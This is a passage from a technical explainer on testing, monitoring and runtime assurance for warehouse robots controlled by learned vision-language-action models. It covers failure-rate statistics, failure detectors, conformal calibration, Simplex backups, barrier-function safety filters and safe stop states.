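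Checking the connections can also reveal mistakes between components that pass their own tests. The controller's 0.25 seconds start when the scanner takes a reading. If the scanner takes a reading every 50 milliseconds, a person who appears just after one may go undetected for almost 50 milliseconds. In that time, a robot and a person approaching each other at 1.2 and 1.5 metres a second would close another 13.5 centimetres, about two-thirds of the 20-centimetre margin, even though both components had met their guarantees.

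The conclusion is only as strong as the weakest guarantee behind it. Even if the speed limiter's guarantee is proved, the scanner's still depends on tests and on the assumption that people keep their feet on the floor. Some hazards can't be divided up this way. Handing someone a knife safely, for example, depends on the model recognising the blade, and nobody can yet prove a useful guarantee that it will.

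### How many hours without a failure?

Where no proof is available, the company has to rely on trial results. If the robot succeeds in 48 of 50 closed-site trials, its observed success rate is 96%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 86% to 99.5%. A robot that fails one time in eight could plausibly have produced the same result.

A system can also pass a long run of tests and still fail many times in operation. After 2,000 staged approaches without a failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.15%. If the fleet makes 40,000 such approaches a year with a person beside the pallet, that rate would mean up to about 60 failures a year.

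For failures during continuous operation, the calculation uses hours. If failures occur independently at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below r, engineers need enough failure-free hours to reduce that chance to 5%, which is T = ln(20) ÷ r, or about 3 ÷ r.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | Time for all 100 robots |
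|---|---|---|
| One in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | About 8 weeks |
| One in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 1.5 years |
| One in a million hours | 3 million | 15 years |

Even one failure in 100,000 hours would mean two a year for this fleet, which would be far too many if each caused a serious injury. If one failure occurred during the test, the company would have to extend the test to about 474,000 hours in total, or 2.4 years, to show the same limit of one in 100,000 hours. Any change to the model in that time would put some of the evidence in doubt.

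Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers. Waymo had driven nearly that distance by June 2026, but much of it while already operating a taxi service.

### Accelerated testing and its assumptions

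Most of those test hours would be uneventful, because a robot driving down an empty aisle has little opportunity to hit anyone. In accelerated testing, engineers concentrate on difficult situations and then adjust the result for how rarely those situations occur.

Suppose a person steps out from behind a pallet in front of a robot once in every 500 robot hours. This would happen 600 times in 300,000 hours. The company could stage 600 such encounters with a moving dummy in 60 hours, at ten an hour. If the robot stops every time, its failure rate per encounter is below 0.5% with 95% confidence. At one encounter per 500 hours, that means less than one collision of this kind per 100,000 hours.

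The calculation is valid, but it assumes that people step out once in every 500 hours. If they step out once in every 100 hours, the same 600 passes support a limit of only one collision in 20,000 hours. The company can reduce this uncertainty before release by counting such encounters with human-driven trucks in the same aisles, though people may behave differently around robots.

The staged encounters also have to resemble real ones. A dummy on a rail moves at a steady speed, while a person may hesitate, turn back or drop something. If all 600 encounters take place at the same corner with newly fitted brakes, they provide much less evidence about other corners and worn brakes than 600 varied encounters would.

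Simulation can make testing even faster, but it adds the simulator's errors to these problems. With a simulator as optimistic as the one in *SO-101 Bench*, many of the 600 passes might have been failures on a real robot. Engineers can also use programs that search for scenes in which the robot has the smallest safety margin. These programs help find faults, but 30 failures in 1,000 such scenes would not mean that the robot fails 3% of the time in the warehouse. To estimate its failure rate there, engineers would need to know how often each scene occurs in ordinary work.

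Accelerated testing also can't include a situation that nobody has listed. If the engineers had never thought of workers leaning out from pallets, they would have to rely on supervised operation to reveal the danger. Five robots would together work about 2,500 hours in three months, so they would have only a 22% chance of encountering something that happens on average once in 10,000 robot hours.

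## Detecting trouble while the system is running

Some dangerous situations will first occur after release. Zheng and colleagues write that the assumptions behind earlier tests and proofs may also stop holding, for instance when a sensor degrades or people change how they work. Monitors check for such problems while the robot is running, so it can slow down, stop or call for help.

### What to monitor

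The simplest monitors check the sensors. A monitor might raise an alarm when a camera image is more than 100 milliseconds old, since a robot moving at 1.2 metres a second covers 12 centimetres in that time. A frozen camera can pass this check if it keeps sending the same picture with new timestamps. Comparing successive images while the wheels are turning would catch that fault.

Engineers can also compare one sensor with another, such as the wheel counters with the scanner, though a disagreement doesn't show which is wrong. Feng and colleagues note that an attacker's laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can cause the same perception failure. This comparison may catch the failure in either case, but it doesn't identify the cause. If both sensors have the same blind spot, they can agree and both be wrong.

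Some operating conditions are easy to check, such as the 200-lux light limit and the 10 kg carton limit, but others are assumptions that nobody checks, such as people keeping their feet on the floor. Zheng and colleagues suggest that future systems could monitor whether their assumptions still hold. For the fleet, a ceiling camera could detect people on pallets.

To detect unfamiliar inputs such as the black pallet wrapping, engineers can compare the model's internal numbers for the current image with those from successful runs. But an unfamiliar image does not always lead to a failure. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, tested a simulated robot on boxes of unusual sizes. The robot still closed the box in 41% of runs, and three detectors based on unfamiliarity raised false alarms in all of those runs.

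A monitor can also check the model's output. Many policies predict several movements ahead, carry out the first few and then predict again, so consecutive predictions overlap in time. If one prediction takes the robot left around a pallet and the next takes it right, the model may be about to fail.

A model can be consistently wrong, for example by pushing steadily against a stuck carton. To catch this, engineers need a progress check, such as testing whether the robot has moved closer to its target in the last 20 seconds.

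### A rule with a margin

Engineers can write many of these checks in signal temporal logic, a notation for rules about measured quantities over time. Its operators include "always" and "eventually", each with a time window. A program can use a robot's data to calculate the margin by which the robot satisfied or broke each rule.

One rule for the fleet is that the robot must always have at least as much clear distance as it needs. Over 0.8 seconds, this is:

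always[0, 0.8 s] (clear distance − needed distance ≥ 0)

Here is a short trace of a robot approaching a pallet, with the needed distance calculated as in Or's warehouse example:

| Time (s) | Speed (m/s) | Clear distance (m) | Needed distance (m) | Difference (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 1.2 | 1.60 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.36 | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.12 | 0.95 | 0.17 |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
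| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.20 |

For an "always" rule, the margin is the smallest difference between the clear distance and the distance required, which is 0.14 metres here. If the robot had not braked after 0.4 seconds, it would have had 0.88 metres clear at 0.6 seconds and needed 0.95, giving a margin of −0.07 metres. At a steady 1.2 metres a second, the difference shrinks by 0.12 metres every tenth of a second, so an alarm set at 0.30 metres would sound a quarter of a second before the robot broke the rule.

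For an "eventually" rule, the margin is the largest value instead. Suppose the robot must come within 0.5 metres of its target in the next 20 seconds. If it gets no closer than 0.8 metres, the margin is −0.3.

These margins depend on the measurements. If the clear distance comes from an old map, the calculated margin can be large even when the true margin is negative. A second rule can limit the age of the data, but no rule about these numbers can reveal a person the sensors have missed.

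### Detectors for learned policies

Researchers have built detectors that calculate a score throughout each run and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold, because nobody can write a simple rule for detecting problems such as a grip that is about to slip.

Sentinel, a detector by Agia and colleagues, combines a consistency check with a progress check. The consistency check samples many predictions at each step and adds up how much they change between steps. The progress check uses a vision-language model to assess from a video of the run whether the robot is making progress. On simulated failures that mostly involved a lack of progress, the consistency check alone caught 44% and the combination caught 93%. The vision-language model took 14 seconds on average to respond, which is fast enough to detect a stuck robot but far too slow to prevent a collision.

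Because collecting examples of every possible failure is impractical, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues trained their detector, FAIL-Detect, only on successful runs (*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, 2025). Of the nine scoring methods they compared, the best overall measured how unlikely the current observation would be in a successful run, and took about 0.04 seconds per step. Sentinel's consistency check took 1.45 seconds per step, and in nearly all their simulated tests it raised the alarm after an average successful run would have ended.

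Both teams used policies trained for a single task. A vision-language-action model can attempt many tasks, so its detector has to work on tasks the detector was not trained on. *SAFE* (2025) describes a small network that reads the model's internal numbers and learns from successful and failed runs of several tasks. The paper reports how often the network scored a failed run higher than a successful one, where 50% is no better than guessing. The network averaged 78% on unseen simulated tasks, compared with 74% for the best older method. On a real arm, no method exceeded 64% on unseen tasks.

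Several detectors build on these ideas. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines measures of unfamiliarity and consistency, and needs no examples of failure. *VLA-Scope* (2026) uses a simple formula to predict how a run will end, so an engineer can see how much the robot's movements contributed to an alarm.

*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) added runs with distracting objects and reworded instructions to the data used to train the detector and set its threshold. On a real robot arm, this raised the detector's F1 score from 0.41 to 0.54 for one policy and from 0.75 to 0.81 for another. F1 combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. But because more than half the runs failed, an alarm that went off in every run would have scored 0.73 and 0.77. These scores are therefore a poor guide to how a detector would perform in a warehouse where nearly every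 run succeeds.

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained the newest of these detectors, VLA-TuG, on the part of each failed run before the failure (*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*). They count a detection only if the alarm comes no later than the failure. Their score is the average share of failures caught in time across false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%, so randomly flagging runs as they begin would score 20.

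When the simulated test involved a new skill, VLA-TuG scored 39 and the better version of *SAFE* scored 30. On unseen real tasks, they scored 25.8 and 25.1, not much better than chance. VLA-TuG also outscored *FailureSpot* (2026), another recent detector, on all unseen simulated tasks. That comparison may be unfair, because *FailureSpot*'s code was not public and Podolinsky and colleagues had to rebuild it from its description.

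| Detector | Unseen tasks? | Real-robot test | Result on the real robot | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel, by Agia and colleagues | No, only changed objects and positions | Pushing a chair, 20 runs | Caught all 10 failures, with 1 false alarm in 10 successes | 9.6 seconds into a run on average |
| FAIL-Detect, by Xu and colleagues | No, only changed conditions | Folding a towel and cleaning up a spill | Balanced accuracy of about 74% for the best scores | Usually before a successful run would have ended |
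| *SAFE* | Yes | 13 tasks on one arm, 3 of them unseen | At most 64% on unseen tasks | Possibly before the failure, in simulation |
| SAFECAST, by Rajaprakash and colleagues | Yes | Moving objects with one arm | F1 of 0.54 and 0.81 | Not part of the F1 score |
| VLA-TuG, by Podolinsky and colleagues | Yes | 8 tasks on one arm, each in turn unseen | Early-detection score of 25.8 on unseen tasks | Counts only alarms no later than the failure |

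All five detectors detect only task failure, so even a perfect one would have raised no alarm during robot 41's near miss. The company could label such unsafe successes as failures before training a detector, but someone would have to find them first.

Speed is another limit. In simulation, VLA-TuG updates its score once every 0.4 seconds, and a robot moving at 1.2 metres a second covers 48 centimetres in that time. The safety controller has to act within 0.25 seconds, so a detector like this could supplement the controller but not replace it.

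### Setting the threshold

Conformal calibration is a way to choose a detector's threshold from successful runs. Suppose the company wants false alarms in at most 5% of successful runs:

1. The company records 99 successful runs that it did not use to train the detector.
2. For each run, a program finds the detector's highest score.
3. The program sorts these 99 scores from smallest to largest.
4. It calculates (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.05) = 95 and uses the 95th smallest score as the threshold. If the result is not a whole number, it rounds up.
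5. During a new run, the monitor raises an alarm if the score exceeds the threshold.

If a new successful run resembles the other 99, its highest score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100 runs. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, which has a 5% chance.

This guarantee doesn't depend on the detector's quality. A detector that produced random scores would also meet the 5% target, but it would miss about 95% of failures.

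Agia and colleagues calibrated their chair test on 10 successful runs, which is too few to guarantee a false-alarm rate of 5%. With 10 runs, the formula gives the 11th smallest score, which doesn't exist. Even the highest of the 10 scores would allow a false-alarm rate of one in 11, or about 9%.

The 5% false-alarm rate is also an average over all the sets of 99 runs the company might have recorded. For any one set, the actual rate will probably be between 2% and 10%, and it has a 44% chance of exceeding 5%. This fits Podolinsky and colleagues' results, in which 57% to 71% of conformal thresholds met their target on familiar tasks.

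They also used a stricter method that sets targets for both false alarms and early detections. It provides no threshold if the data can't support both targets, which happened in 4 to 7 of 14 cases. On familiar tasks, every threshold it provided met both targets.

FAIL-Detect and *SAFE* use the same calibration principle, but their threshold changes during the run because a score that is normal while the arm is reaching might be unusual while it is carrying something.

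### What a new site can do to the guarantee

Both methods assume that later runs resemble the calibration runs. Suppose the threshold at the first warehouse is 0.70, and 40 of the 99 calibration runs had a highest score above 0.60. A second warehouse has dimmer lights, which add 0.10 to every score without making the robot less successful. About 40% of successful runs there would cause a false alarm, eight times the target rate. A change that lowered the scores would reduce false alarms but could hide real failures.

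Xu and colleagues saw the first problem on real robots when they started with a crumpled towel and a spatula beside it, or used a green towel that was not in the training data. Most detectors performed worse in these conditions with thresholds set from ordinary runs, and some flagged nearly every run. Some of the successful runs were slow and jerky, and Xu and colleagues suggest that these runs should perhaps count as failures.

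False-alarm rates can also exceed their targets on new tasks. *SAFE* exceeded its target on three of five benchmarks when its threshold came from other tasks. In Podolinsky and colleagues' tests, conformal thresholds met their false-alarm target on unseen tasks in at most 21% of cases. The stricter method met it with 40% to 86% of the thresholds it provided, but neither method guarantees the false-alarm rate on unseen tasks.

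The company should therefore recalibrate with supervised runs at each new site, and again after changing the camera or model. Rajaprakash and colleagues' results suggest that varied calibration runs help, but engineers can include only the variations they have thought of.

### How often is an alarm right?

Even a monitor that meets its target can be wrong in most of its alarms. Suppose one pick in 1,000 fails dangerously, and a monitor catches 90% of those failures but falsely flags 5% of the other picks. In 100,000 picks:

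- 100 fail dangerously, and the monitor catches 90 of them.
- 99,900 do not, and the monitor flags 4,995 of them.

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms, about 1.8%, are correct. For half of its alarms to be correct, the monitor could raise at most 90 false alarms in 99,900 picks, a false-alarm rate of about 0.09%.

Podolinsky and colleagues give the general formula, in which p is the share of runs that fail, c is the share of failures the monitor catches, and f is its false-alarm rate:

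share of alarms that are right = pc ÷ (pc + (1 − p)f)

Their stricter method guarantees that 58% to 71% of alarms are correct, but in simulations where about 58% of runs failed. If only one run in 1,000 failed and the error rates stayed the same, the guarantee would fall to between 0.1% and 0.2%.

Suppose each of the 100 robots makes 30 picks an hour, or 24,000 a day for the whole fleet. The monitor would raise about 1,220 alarms a day, of which about 22 would be correct. At two minutes each, checking them would take about 41 hours a day, enough work for five people. People who deal with mostly false alarms tend to respond to alarms more slowly or start ignoring them (alarm fatigue), so some of the 22 correct alarms might get no response.

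Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more failures. A conformal guarantee of 0.09% would require more than 1,100 successful calibration runs.

The company could instead require two monitors to agree before alerting a person. If each has the error rates above and their errors are independent, they would catch 81 of the 100 dangerous failures and falsely flag about 250 of the other picks. About 24% of alarms would then indicate a dangerous failure. Sentinel, by contrast, raises an alarm if either of its checks does, which catches more failures but adds false alarms.

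### Blind spots that a monitor shares with the model

A dirty lens could mislead every monitor that uses the same camera, so their errors would not be independent.

A monitor can also share a blind spot with the model it checks. *SAFE* and VLA-TuG both read numbers the model calculates from its camera images. The worker beside robot 41 was outside the camera's view, so the images and the detector's score could both have looked normal. A monitor with its own sensor would be less likely to miss the worker.

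Even a detector that receives good images may make little use of them. Xu and colleagues found that some of their scores depended mainly on simpler information, such as whether the gripper was open.

Engineers can look for shared blind spots by testing the model and the monitor on the same staged scenes. Suppose each misses the danger in 10 of 100 scenes. If their errors were independent, they would both miss it in about one scene. If they both miss it in eight, the monitor adds little protection.

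### Testing a monitor by injecting faults

Real faults are too rare to provide enough test cases for a monitor. Engineers can create faults on purpose, called fault injection, as in the hardware-in-the-loop tests before release. If the robot is moving, they should inject faults on a closed site with nobody nearby.

| Injected fault | Check that should raise an alarm |
|---|---|
| Repeat one camera image for two seconds with new time stamps | Comparison of successive images |
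| Add 15% to the wheel-counter readings | Comparison of wheel and scanner distances |
| Load last month's map | Limit on the age of data, or comparison of the map with the scanner |
| Turn the camera by half a degree, then one, then two | Comparison of object positions from the camera and the scanner |
| Hold a carton so that the arm can't lift it | Progress towards the target |

Small faults are worth testing as well as large ones because they show how severe a fault must be before the monitor detects it. Engineers should also include runs without faults, because otherwise a monitor that always raised an alarm would get a perfect score. Where possible, they should alter the data before it reaches either the model or the monitor, since this can reveal faults that the model mishandles and the monitor misses.

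For each fault, the engineers record whether the alarm came and how long it took. An alarm should count as a miss if it came too late for the robot to respond. Feng and colleagues suggest also measuring how often the robot's fallback succeeds after an injected fault, and how long it takes.

To show with 95% confidence that a monitor catches at least 90% of faults of one type, engineers need 29 detections in a row. If the monitor misses one, they need 46 trials in total with no further misses. The trials should vary in load, light and position.

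Injected faults may be easier to detect than real ones. Dust builds up on a lens over months, and a monitor that compares each image with the last may catch a sudden smear but miss the dust. Results from simulated faults can also mislead. When Xu and colleagues moved a simulated camera up by 10 centimetres during a run, thresholds from ordinary runs still worked well, but their changes to real scenes caused much more trouble.

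Fault injection also can't reveal a danger that involves no fault, such as the worker leaning out from a pallet. Engineers still have to stage that scene with a dummy and check whether any monitor responds.

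## Stopping or correcting an unsafe action

An alarm prevents an accident only if something then changes what the machine is doing. In May 2016, a student F-16 pilot passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. The unconscious pilot could not respond to the cockpit warnings or the instructor's shouts over the radio. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this case to introduce runtime assurance, in which a trusted system overrides a controller that nobody can fully verify, such as a person or a learned model.

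### A simple backup for a complex controller

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, from the 1990s. An advanced controller proposes each command. A decision module checks whether the system would remain safe and, if not, hands control to a simple backup controller. In the fleet, the vision-language-action model would be the advanced controller, and the backup might only bring the robot to a controlled stop. Engineers verify the decision module and the backup but not the model. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) makes clear that the safety guarantee holds only if both verified parts run correctly.

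Aircraft engineers have a standard for this design, ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It presents runtime assurance as an alternative to proving a complex function safe at the design stage, and its examples include a machine-learning autopilot. ASTM wrote it with unmanned aircraft in mind, so a warehouse company can use its ideas but can't cite compliance with it as evidence that a robot is safe.

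Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain two of those ideas in *ASTM F3269*, using a draft of the standard's current edition. The trusted parts need the same level of assurance that the complex function would have needed for its task, and they must not rely directly on data from untrusted parts. If the fleet's decision module relied on the model's data about where people are, it would repeat the model's mistakes.

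Engineers also have to check that every condition in which the complex function operates is covered by a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the larger system safe. Where either is missing, they have to build it or forbid operation in that condition. In the example of the worker who kneels on a pallet, the monitor is missing, because the fleet can stop but has no trusted sensor to trigger the stop.

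Hobbs and colleagues count it as an important practical benefit that engineers need not repeat the safety verification when the advanced controller changes. The company could replace weights 14 with weights 16 without verifying the speed limiter again. But they add that engineers still need some confidence in the advanced controller, even with runtime assurance. The limiter does not affect whether a robot running the new weights hands someone a knife blade-first, so the company would still have to test for that.

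### When the backup has to take over

A machine can still be within its safety limits when it is too late to keep it there. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit anything, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. The decision module therefore has to consider whether the machine's state is recoverable, meaning that the backup can keep the machine within its limits from then on.

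Because the runtime monitor checks the machine only at intervals, it has to act before the machine leaves the set of recoverable states. A common solution, described in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), is to shrink that set by a margin that depends on how fast the state can change and how long it is until the next check.

Suppose the fleet's decision module checks the clear distance to a fixed obstacle every 0.1 seconds. At 1.2 metres a second, a robot needs 0.75 metres to stop, including the braking delay calculated earlier. If the module triggers the backup only when the clear distance is below 0.75 metres, a reading of 0.76 metres won't trigger it. By the next check, the robot has only 0.64 metres left, and it will hit the obstacle at about 0.6 metres a second even though the backup works perfectly.

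The model might also speed up between checks. If it can accelerate at 1 m/s², the robot could cover 12.5 centimetres before the next check and be travelling at 1.3 metres a second, from which it needs 0.85 metres to stop. The switching condition should therefore be:

switch if clear distance < distance covered before the next check + stopping distance from the highest speed possible by then

In this example, the module has to switch at 0.98 metres.

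If the margin is large, the backup will often take over unnecessarily, when the model would have slowed down by itself. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) address this by calculating the recoverable region for the current situation and choosing among several backup controllers. Their mobile robot design stayed safe when they injected faults.

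If the model regains control as soon as the clear distance reaches 0.98 metres, it may drive forward and trigger the backup again, so that control keeps switching between the two and the robot moves jerkily. Engineers can prevent this by setting a higher threshold for returning control to the model, such as 1.3 metres.

### Deciding whether to authorize an action

Simplex makes one decision, which is who controls the machine. Or proposes a broader check, runtime authorization, that would examine each action before the hardware carries it out. The check takes in the proposed action, the estimated state of the world, the constraints in force and the runtime evidence, such as sensor health and the age of the data. It has five possible outcomes:

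| Outcome | Example from the fleet |
|---|---|
| Authorize | The data are current and the movement is within every limit |
| Modify | The model requests 1.2 metres a second, and the check reduces it to 1.0 |
| Block | The requested path enters a closed aisle, so the robot waits for another proposal |
| Fallback | The scanner data are too old, so the robot makes a controlled stop |
| Escalate | The target pallet is leaning, so the robot asks a supervisor |

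Or also formally defines silent failure. It occurs when the check authorizes an action that would not have been permissible in the true state of the world, that the evidence was too weak to justify, or both. The second condition includes actions that turn out to be permissible only by luck, such as when a robot relies on an hour-old map to drive through an aisle that happens to be empty.

The first condition is harder to use because the robot never has access to the true state. Engineers can apply it in simulation, in staged tests or after an incident, but not while the robot is working. During operation, they can instead require an action to be safe in every state that is possible given the sensor errors. Even this would not have helped robot 41, because its camera did not show the worker at all.

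To test such a check, Or suggests measuring the share of unsafe proposals in which it intervenes, the share of unsafe proposals in which it intervenes before the robot is committed to moving, and the share of safe proposals it interrupts. If engineers stage 100 unsafe proposals and the check intervenes in 95, but too late in ten of those, the first measure is 95% and the second is 85%. The second is the one that matters to a person in the aisle. Or's formulas count modifying, blocking and escalating as interventions but omit fallback, so a check that correctly ordered a controlled stop would be counted as a miss. This looks like an oversight, and anyone adopting the measures should count fallback as an intervention too.

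The paper is a literature review and proposal rather than a field trial, and its author, Or, is the founder and chief executive of a company, STATE16. The paper's vocabulary is useful for comparing designs and deciding what to log about each decision, but the paper doesn't show that a robot with such a check injures fewer people.

### Correcting a speed with a control barrier function

A check that modifies actions needs a rule for how far to change them. For movement, engineers often use a control barrier function, which measures how far the robot is from breaking a safety rule. If the robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a person, the function is:

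h = distance − 0.5

The rule is satisfied as long as h is zero or more. To keep it there, the filter limits how fast h may shrink:

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

Here α is a rate constant that engineers choose. The robot may approach quickly when h is large, but the permitted approach speed falls as h shrinks and reaches zero at the minimum distance.

Suppose a person is standing still 1.5 metres away and α is 1 per second, so h is 1.0 metre. Driving towards the person at speed v reduces h by v metres a second, so v can be at most α × h = 1 × 1.0 = 1.0 metre a second. If the model outputs a speed of 1.2 metres a second, the filter reduces it to 1.0, but it leaves a speed of 0.8 unchanged. The limit falls to 0.5 metres a second at a distance of 1 metre, and to 0.1 at 0.6 metres.

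The rate constant α has to be low enough for the brakes to provide the required deceleration. A robot that follows this limit slows down at α × v, which is 1.0 m/s² at the start of the example and well within the fleet's braking capacity of 1.6 m/s². With α set to 2, the robot could keep driving at 1.2 metres a second until it was 1.1 metres from the person, but it would then have to slow down at 2.4 m/s², which is more than its brakes can provide. The formula also ignores the braking delay, so engineers have to add a margin for it.

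The limit on the robot's speed changes when the person moves. If she walks towards the robot at 0.8 metres a second, the robot may approach her at no more than 0.2. If she walks at 1.5 metres a second, the robot must back away at 0.5 to satisfy the rule. If a pallet blocks its retreat, no command satisfies the rule, and the designers must have decided beforehand what the robot does in that case.

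### When the distance is wrong

The calculation depends on an accurate distance measurement. Suppose the sensors always overestimate the distance by 0.3 metres. When the person is 1.2 metres away, the filter uses 1.5 and permits 1.0 metre a second instead of 0.7. It will also let the robot come as close as 0.2 metres to her, while its records show that the robot kept the required half-metre.

An outdated position can be worse. Suppose the robot stops updating its estimate of the person's position, and she then steps 1 metre closer. At the moment of contact, the filter still calculates a distance of 1 metre and allows the robot to move at 0.5 metres a second, so the margin in the log never falls below zero.

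Engineers can guard against a distance sensor's error by subtracting the error's known bound from the reading, as they do with the stopping distance. With a bound of 0.3 metres, a reading of 1.5 metres gives a speed limit of 0.7 metres a second.

### Safety filters on vision-language-action models

Since late 2025, several teams have added barrier filters to vision-language-action models without retraining them. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model to identify the most dangerous obstacle in the scene, locates it with depth cameras, and encloses it and the robot's hand in ellipsoids. At each step, the filter finds the command closest to the action model's that satisfies the barrier condition. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracks moving obstacles, and *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal,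 2026) also protects the wrist and forearm.

All three started from the same model, π0.5. The table compares runs without and with each filter.

| Filter | Test | Runs with a collision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Simulation, still obstacles, all tasks | 82.9% → 31.1% | 57.8% → 67.5% |
| Hu and colleagues | Simulation, still obstacles, long tasks | 83.5% → 40.2% | 54.3% → 46.3% |
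| Park and colleagues | Simulation, moving obstacles, "Spatial" tasks | 84.5% → 29.0% | 86.5% → 66.5% |
| Park and colleagues | Simulation, moving obstacles, "Goal" tasks | 90.0% → 30.5% | 79.0% → 86.0% |
| Agarwal | Simulation, six conditions, five with a moving hazard | 65.6% → 27.3% | 62.9% → 61.4% |
| Agarwal | Real arm, hazard carried by hand | 11 of 16 → 3 of 16 | 13 of 16 → 11 of 16 |

The filters prevented many collisions, and they raised task success in some cases and lowered it in others. Hu and colleagues say the gains came because an unfiltered robot often knocks over an obstacle, which then hides the object it needs. They attribute some failures to the filter pushing the arm into positions that are rare in the model's training data, where the model behaves erratically.

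An average can also hide an increase in task failures. In Agarwal's tests with still obstacles, the share of runs in which the robot avoided the hazard but failed its task rose from 1.5% to 21.9% when the gripper, wrist and forearm were all protected. In a warehouse, someone may have to walk into the aisle to free the robot each time this happens.

The real-arm result is encouraging, but it comes from only 16 runs, and three touches in 16 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 46%. Agarwal's simulated collision counts are strict because they include any run that disturbs the hazard by more than a millimetre. If only contact between the robot and the hazard counts as a collision, the rate fell from 53.9% to 13.2%.

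Most of the remaining problems come from perception. Hu and colleagues prove that the hand can't hit the obstacle if the system has identified the right obstacle and enclosed all of it. They attribute the remaining collisions mainly to cases where the system failed to do so. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) likewise found that filters given the true obstacle positions preserved task success better than filters that worked from images.

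To isolate the effect of an outdated position, Park and colleagues gave one filter the obstacle's exact location at the start of each run and never updated it. On the moving "Goal" tasks, the robot collided in 90.5% of runs with this filter and 90.0% with no filter. Agarwal found that the filter kept 82% of its benefit when the hazard had moved 2.5 centimetres from its recorded position, but only 28% when it had moved 5 centimetres.

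The two teams' filters also respond differently when no command satisfies the barrier. Park and colleagues' filter makes an emergency stop. Agarwal's runs the model's original command and logs the event, so it gives no protection when the geometry is tightest. A robot near people would need a certified fallback, which Agarwal acknowledges the filter lacks.

None of these filters is close to being a safety function. The hazards in Agarwal's physical tests were a bottle and a box, and on average more than a quarter of the simulated runs still ended in a collision. In the fleet, a filter like this could reduce broken goods and the demands on the safety controller, but the company couldn't use it to justify a smaller protective zone.

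### Why cutting power is not always safe

The fleet's safety controller stops a robot by cutting power to its motors. This works well for a wheeled base with brakes that engage when the power fails, but it may make other machines, or even the same robot in a different position, more dangerous.

| Situation | Effect of cutting power | A safer way to end the action |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot in a clear aisle | It brakes and stands still | The same |
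| Arm holding a carton overhead with a suction gripper | The carton falls | Hold still on reserve power, then lower the carton once nobody is underneath |
| Robot in front of a fire exit | It blocks the exit | Creep to a marked bay |
| Humanoid carrying a box | It falls, possibly onto someone | Put down the box and kneel |
| Driverless car in a traffic lane | It blocks the lane, and another car may hit it | Pull over, unless someone may be under or against the car |

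The exception in the last row comes from the robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian while pulling over. A fallback that is right in most situations can be the worst choice in others, so the system needs a way to detect which situation it is in.

*Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) recommends that companies define approved exit states, the conditions a robot may end in when it loses permission to continue. Stopping halfway through a physical action can itself create a risk. Some exit states may already exist in PackML, a standard set of operating states for packaging machines, or in ISA-88, a standard for batch control, but engineers should check whether they cover what the robot does now.

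Gill-Lakhowal also distinguishes between a robot losing permission and a robot having a fault. If a supervisor closes an aisle while a healthy robot is moving safely through it, the robot has time to set down its carton and leave. A robot whose scanner has failed may not be able to travel anywhere safely. Using one stop command for both cases would prevent the healthy robot from leaving the aisle.

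Gill-Lakhowal suggests testing the exits by withdrawing permission at random moments and comparing the robot's behaviour with the plan. A small number of random trials can easily miss a brief fault. Suppose a pick lasts 20 seconds and the exit fails only during the half-second when the gripper transfers the carton's weight. Twenty random withdrawals have a 40% chance of hitting that half-second at least once. Engineers need 119 for a 95% chance, or they can time some withdrawals to coincide with the transfer.

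### A standard for robots that have to balance

A robot that must keep balancing needs power, working motors and working balance software to carry out its fallback. If a humanoid takes two seconds to kneel, all of these must keep working for two seconds after the fault that made it kneel. The fleet's wheeled robots, by contrast, come to a stop if they lose either their computer or power.

According to BSI, the British standards body, ISO 3691-4 for driverless industrial trucks excludes such machines, ISO 10218 for industrial robots doesn't address the risks of robots moving around, and ISO 13482 doesn't apply in industrial settings.

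ISO is writing a new standard to fill the gap, ISO 25785-1, *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It covers machines that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power", including those with legs or with wheels like a self-balancing scooter's. By June 2026, the draft had reached the committee stage, in which national members review and comment on it. The German standards body DIN lists a European version that it began work on in January. Until ISO publishes the standard, a manufacturer can follow the draft but can't show conformity with the final version.

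Its scope is also limited to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it won't cover a humanoid in a shop or a home. Part 1 deals with the robot itself, and a separate part will deal with fitting it into a particular workplace. That part will matter a great deal to a warehouse, because where people stand largely determines whom a falling robot could hit. The fleet's own robots don't need to balance, and ISO has a separate working draft for other industrial mobile robots.

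### Should learned components be part of the safety function?

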